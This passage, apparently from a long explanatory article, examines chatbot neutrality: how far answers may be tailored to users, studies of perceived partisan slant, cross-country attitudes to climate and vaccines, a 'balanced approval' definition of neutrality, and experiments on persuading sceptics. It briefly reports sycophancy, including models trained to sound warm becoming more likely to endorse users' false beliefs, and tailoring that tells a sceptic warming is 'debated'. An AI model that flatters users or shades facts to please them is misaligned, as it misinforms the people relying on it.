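| Tone and reading level | A child gets an analogy, an adult a definition | Yes, if the main point stays the same |
| Examples | A farmer hears about drought, a city dweller about heatwaves | Yes |
| Detail | A doctor gets the confidence intervals | Yes |
| Choice of facts | One user hears about border enforcement, another about geography | Only if the user's question or situation calls for it |
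| Stated confidence | A sceptic hears that the cause of warming is "debated" | No |
| The factual answer | A user who fears vaccines hears that they cause autism | No |
| Policy advice | Advice on a carbon tax reflects the user's priorities | Yes, if the user stated them and the answer says so |

The choice of facts is the hardest case, because two true answers can leave opposite impressions. One Qwen3 answer on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict emphasised that Arab leaders had rejected the UN partition plan, while another described two national movements seeking self-determination in the same territory. A person who read only one would have a partial account. Tailoring has gone too far if either user, on seeing the other's answer, would learn that the chatbot had withheld something important.

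Some differences pass this check. A parent whose child has had a fever-related seizure needs to hear about the small extra risk from the combined measles and chickenpox injection, which another parent might not ask about. A conservative who distrusts NASA may find Richard Muller's separate temperature record more convincing. Citing it changes the supporting evidence but not the conclusion. Radio Free reports that the Global Witness campaigners would also accept personalised information, as long as the chatbot doesn't endorse misleading claims or unreliable sources.

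Policy advice can differ more, because users have different priorities. Someone who cares most about fuel bills and someone who cares most about future generations may reasonably receive different advice about a carbon tax, but the predicted effects on emissions and prices should be the same for both. But chatbots may not be ready to give such advice on complicated plans. The UNESCO researchers asked models whether combining two climate policies would strengthen their effects, weaken them or simply add them together. The models were right 33.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

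Tone is the easiest thing to justify changing to suit the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates praise from agreement with a false claim. A model that calls a question "truly insightful" and then answers correctly that 18 − 12 = 6 has flattered the user but not misinformed them. But changing a model's tone can also make its answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that when users expressed false beliefs, models trained to sound warmer had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. A developer who wants a chatbot to sound kinder to worried parents therefore has to check that it still answers their questions about vaccines correctly.

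## How audiences judge the same answer, and whether their view should decide

Readers would judge a chatbot's answer differently even if it gave everyone the same facts. Its perceived slant, the political lean readers see in it, depends on both the wording and what they already believe. Some researchers measure perceived slant because it may affect people's trust in chatbots. Others go further and define neutrality as approval from both sides, a definition that works better for value judgements than for empirical claims.

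### What American readers see as slanted

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 political topics, including the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written them, and judged which party the answers favoured, making 180,126 assessments in total.

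*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it at all eight companies rather than seven. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least, with OpenAI's perceived slant about four times as large. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok ranked furthest to the left in a later run with models released by late summer 2025.

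The Democrats' ratings are the most informative. People with strong views tend to see neutral coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the "hostile media effect". It could explain why Republicans see a left-wing slant, but it would lead Democrats to see a right-wing one. Nor can superior knowledge of the facts explain much of the result, because most of the questions were about values. One model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, recommended abolishing the death penalty because it allows no second chance. Its answer left out victims' families and the question of deterrence, and readers rated it left-leaning. (The Washington Post built its June 2026 test on the same questions, though *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* found that one-sided answers became much rarer without the Post's instructions on length and style.)

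When Westwood and his colleagues also instructed models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent and readers saw less slant in them. The effect was particularly clear among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), and they also became modestly more interested in using the models. Hall adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers rated as unslanted. That may overstate people's preference for neutrality, since readers who liked an answer may have been more likely to call it unslanted.

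Hall says that a model should drop neutrality and state a conclusion plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. His example of misplaced neutrality is Gemini, which in February 2024 would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more. He also told Harrison that people may see bias in an answer that simply gives the facts.

There is some evidence that people's existing views affect how credible they find AI answers. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate and then rate its credibility. The participants' own characteristics mattered most. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found the claims and answers more credible, as did younger people, those who paid attention to climate change and those who knew ChatGPT well. But participants held their own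 conversations, so sceptics may also have asked different questions and received different answers.

Someone who finds a correct answer less credible isn't necessarily hostile to the chatbot. Suppose two readers both think that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. One starts out 90% sure that humans are warming the planet, the other only 10% sure. If the chatbot answers that they are, the probability that its answer is correct is

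> first reader: (0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 97%
>
> second reader: (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

The two readers trusted the chatbot equally and calculated correctly. The second reader gave a low rating because of a mistaken starting point, and the answer may have no fault. A company that treated such ratings as a measure of bias would correct the answer when the mistake was the reader's.

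### The same claim in different countries

Americans' reactions are a poor guide to what people elsewhere find political. The statement that humans are warming the planet is partisan in the United States but ordinary in much of the world. In a 2023 Ipsos poll, 82% of Democrats but only 27% of Republicans said that human activity was the main cause of climate change. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues compared the United States with 24 other countries in 2018 and found that the link between conservatism and climate scepticism was weak in most countries, and stronger and more consistent in the United States than in the others.

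Comparisons of climate denial between countries depend on the survey question. Pearls and Irritations' *Generative debunking of climate myths using AI* cites a 2020 study that put "climate denialism" at 8% in Australia, lower than in the United States and Sweden but above the global average of 3%. The survey question was how serious a problem climate change is, so the "deniers" could include people who accept that humans cause climate change but expect its effects to be mild.

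Countries differ in how common doubts about vaccines are and in which political groups hold them. In the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey of more than 140 countries, a third of French respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, the highest share of any country surveyed, while 97% of people in Bangladesh agreed. In the United States, the doubts now follow party lines. Gallup found in 2024 that 20% of adults thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, including 31% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats (counting independents who lean towards each party). But in France in 2020, supporters of both the far left and the far right were more likely than others to say they would refuse a Covid-19 vaccine, so a test that counts vaccine doubt as right-wing would make little sense there.

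The link between politics and trust in scientists also varies by country. Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues surveyed about 72,000 people in 68 countries and reported in 2025 that trust was moderately high overall. People on the right trusted scientists less in the United States and several other Western countries. In most countries, trust was not clearly related to left–right politics, and in a few, people on the right trusted scientists more.

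The Pew Research Center surveyed 34 countries in 2019, and in the median country 94% of people said it was important for women to have the same rights as men. But when Pew asked whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, about 80% of Indians agreed, compared with 13% of Americans and 7% of Swedes. People can evidently support equal rights and reject one of their plainest applications, much as governments do when they attach reservations to a treaty. Even the general principle that society should accept homosexuality lacks support in many places. Agreement ranged from 94% in Sweden to 7% in Nigeria. In South Korea, 60% of people with no religion agreed, compared with 24% of Christians.

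A chatbot that says without qualification that society should accept gay people is taking a moral position, perhaps a good one. Readers in Lagos will notice this sooner than readers in Stockholm.

### Neutrality as approval from both sides

If people see politics in different places, one response is to let the people on each side of an issue decide what counts as neutral. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, proposed such a definition in May. They sort people by their position on the issue, not by party, and measure how much each side approves of each possible answer. They discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain form what economists call a Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is then the one on the frontier for which the two sides' approval is closest:

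> neutral answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the approval scores from the two sides. Stray and colleagues call this point "maximum equal approval".

They tested the idea on 20 American disputes:

- **Economy and welfare:** carbon taxes, child labour laws, healthcare, labour unions, the minimum wage, student debt, taxes on the wealthy and universal basic income
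- **Rights and equality:** abortion, affirmative action, diversity programmes at work, gun control, hate speech and transgender athletes
- **Government, crime and immigration:** birthright citizenship, the death penalty, deportation, the electoral college, police funding and school vouchers

For each issue, the team took ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 participants each read four answers and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), with 0.5 as neutral.

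| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

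Both sides liked Grok's usual answers less than the balanced ones, though the gap in approval between the sides was just as small. This is why the definition requires an answer to be on the frontier as well as have a small gap. Otherwise, an answer that both sides disliked equally would count as neutral. The balanced answer was the best by this measure on 60% of the issues.

On average, people rated the balanced answer only about six points out of 100 lower than an answer that took their own side, and Stray and colleagues report a loss in approval of under 10% for both sides. The loss was much larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. They attribute these losses to dislike of seeing the other side included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone who believes that abortion kills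 a child may object to a balanced answer as most people would object to one on slavery, and an approval score can't show whether they are right.

For a question such as whether to tax carbon, the definition improves on a single left–right scale, because opinions on issues such as labour unions and the death penalty often don't fit that scale. Developers can also check it against people's reactions, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on models to grade answers. But even questions about values involve facts. A paragraph against the minimum wage could exaggerate job losses and still win approval from both sides if neither knew the research.

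### When one side rejects a fact

Stray and colleagues chose questions that depend on values, so they ask about carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing. They suspect that most factual disputes are also partly about values, such as which sources deserve trust. They also expect that seeking approval from both sides will make answers more accurate, because each side will mark down misleading arguments from the other, but they leave this for future research to test.

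To see how the measure could fail, suppose that people who accept human-caused warming and people who reject it rate three answers to the question "Have humans caused most of the recent warming?"

| Answer | People who accept it | People who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", with the evidence | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| "Scientists are still divided" | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| "No, it is natural" | 0.20 | 0.80 |

None of the three answers does better than another with both groups, so all three are on the frontier. The measure then selects "Scientists are still divided", which is false but has no gap between the two groups.

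Suppose people who accept the evidence object to the misleading answer, as Stray and colleagues predict, and their score for it falls to 0.35. The gap between the two sides' scores is then 0.20, compared with 0.40 for the accurate answer, so a rule that favors the smaller gap still picks the misleading one. A rule that picks the answer with the highest score from its less satisfied side would choose the accurate one, whose lower score is 0.40 rather than 0.35. Stray and colleagues found that the choice between these rules made little difference on their 20 issues, but on a disputed fact it could determine whether the chosen answer is true.

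Under this measure, people in different countries would also get different facts. Where hardly anybody rejects human-caused warming, the plain answer would score best because there is no second side to satisfy. Stray and colleagues suggest one way to decide which views count as sides. If an answer has room for *k* positions, it should include the view of any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. By Gallup's figures, an answer with room for five positions would have to include the view that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent. Wikipedia's editors would not treat that level of public support as a reason to include it, because they weigh views by their support in reliable sources.

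Approval is still useful for choosing among accurate answers. A chatbot could open an answer on warming by dismissing the user's doubts as propaganda, or by explaining why the Sun was a plausible cause and which measurements ruled it out. Both answers might be accurate, but the second would probably offend fewer people, which a survey could check.

### Whether people learn from a chatbot they distrust

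Stray and colleagues defend approval mainly on practical grounds. They think neutrality exists to keep both sides' trust, and they would rather have one source that everybody uses than a separate one for each side. Even an accurate source informs nobody if nobody trusts it. The less people learn from chatbots they distrust, the more this argument supports hedging on facts.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and why they believed it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that argued against it. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

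| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so an appearance of neutrality may still help a little. In the second experiment, participants' belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who had discussed something unrelated. Pooling this experiment with two earlier ones, Costello and colleagues estimated a fall of 10.7 points even among people with low trust in AI. But most participants still leaned towards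 their theory afterwards.

Telling people that an AI favours the party they oppose makes it less persuasive than a general warning that AI can be biased does. In the experiment on economic misconceptions in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, some of the 2,144 participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement with the misconception then fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was 28% less than the 1.20-point fall among people who had read no warning. The participants warned about the opposing party also wrote more and argued back more. The general warning made almost no difference.

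The objection about trust is therefore partly right. A partisan reputation reduced the chatbot's effect by more than a quarter, so a company has good reason to avoid one. But nearly three-quarters of the effect remained, and in Costello and colleagues' work, most of the chatbot's effect came from facts and arguments. Giving up the facts to gain trust might therefore weaken an answer overall. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a plain answer with a hedged one.

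The results on climate are more mixed. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, people described their main reservation and a model then addressed it. The conversations substantially weakened those reservations, though less among Republicans, and 35% to 40% of the effect lasted a month. Telling people about the scientific consensus did not weaken them. However, only some of the reservations were factual errors. About 15% of participants thought the causes of climate change were natural, but 8% worried about what climate policies would do to the economy. The study also counted donations to a climate charity as a success, although persuading someone to donate is different from correcting a mistake. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports two smaller experiments in which ChatGPT had modest, inconsistent effects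 on sceptics' views that did not last. Six rounds of conversation worked no better than three.

Chatbots also have less of an advantage over good ordinary material. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were unvaccinated against HPV, or might have been. A three-minute chat raised parents' intention to vaccinate, but no more than government leaflets did. After 45 days only the leaflets still had an effect, and neither had increased reported vaccinations. Public agencies that many people distrust wrote those leaflets.

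Even a plain statement of the consensus can help. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports the results of trying one on 10,527 people. The statement considerably improved their estimates of how far scientists agree (by 0.47 standard deviations), but changed their own beliefs about climate change by 0.1 standard deviations or less. It worked better on people with right-leaning views and on those with less trust in climate scientists, perhaps because they had more to correct. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a "crisis" made no difference, so a chatbot can leave out that word without making its answer less effective.

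People who like a chatbot less can still move further towards the consensus. *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports on 3,290 people who talked to GPT-3, a much older model, about climate change or Black Lives Matter. The quarter of participants with the most doubts about climate change were less satisfied than the others and less willing to continue or to recommend the chatbot, yet their views moved towards the consensus by 0.2 points more on a five-point scale. Some of that movement may not reflect a real change of mind, because people with extreme scores on a first survey tend to score closer to the average on a second, and the study had no control group to measure this. Their reluctance to continue also matters, because participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually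 for payment, while an ordinary user who dislikes an answer can close the window or switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

Bago, Muller and Bonnefon point out in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science* that sceptics often avoid climate information. They had a model write accurate new headlines for climate science articles that would lead readers to expect less disagreement and feel less negative. People bookmarked and upvoted more of the articles, with the largest increase among the most sceptical, and those who engaged with the articles moved towards the scientific consensus.
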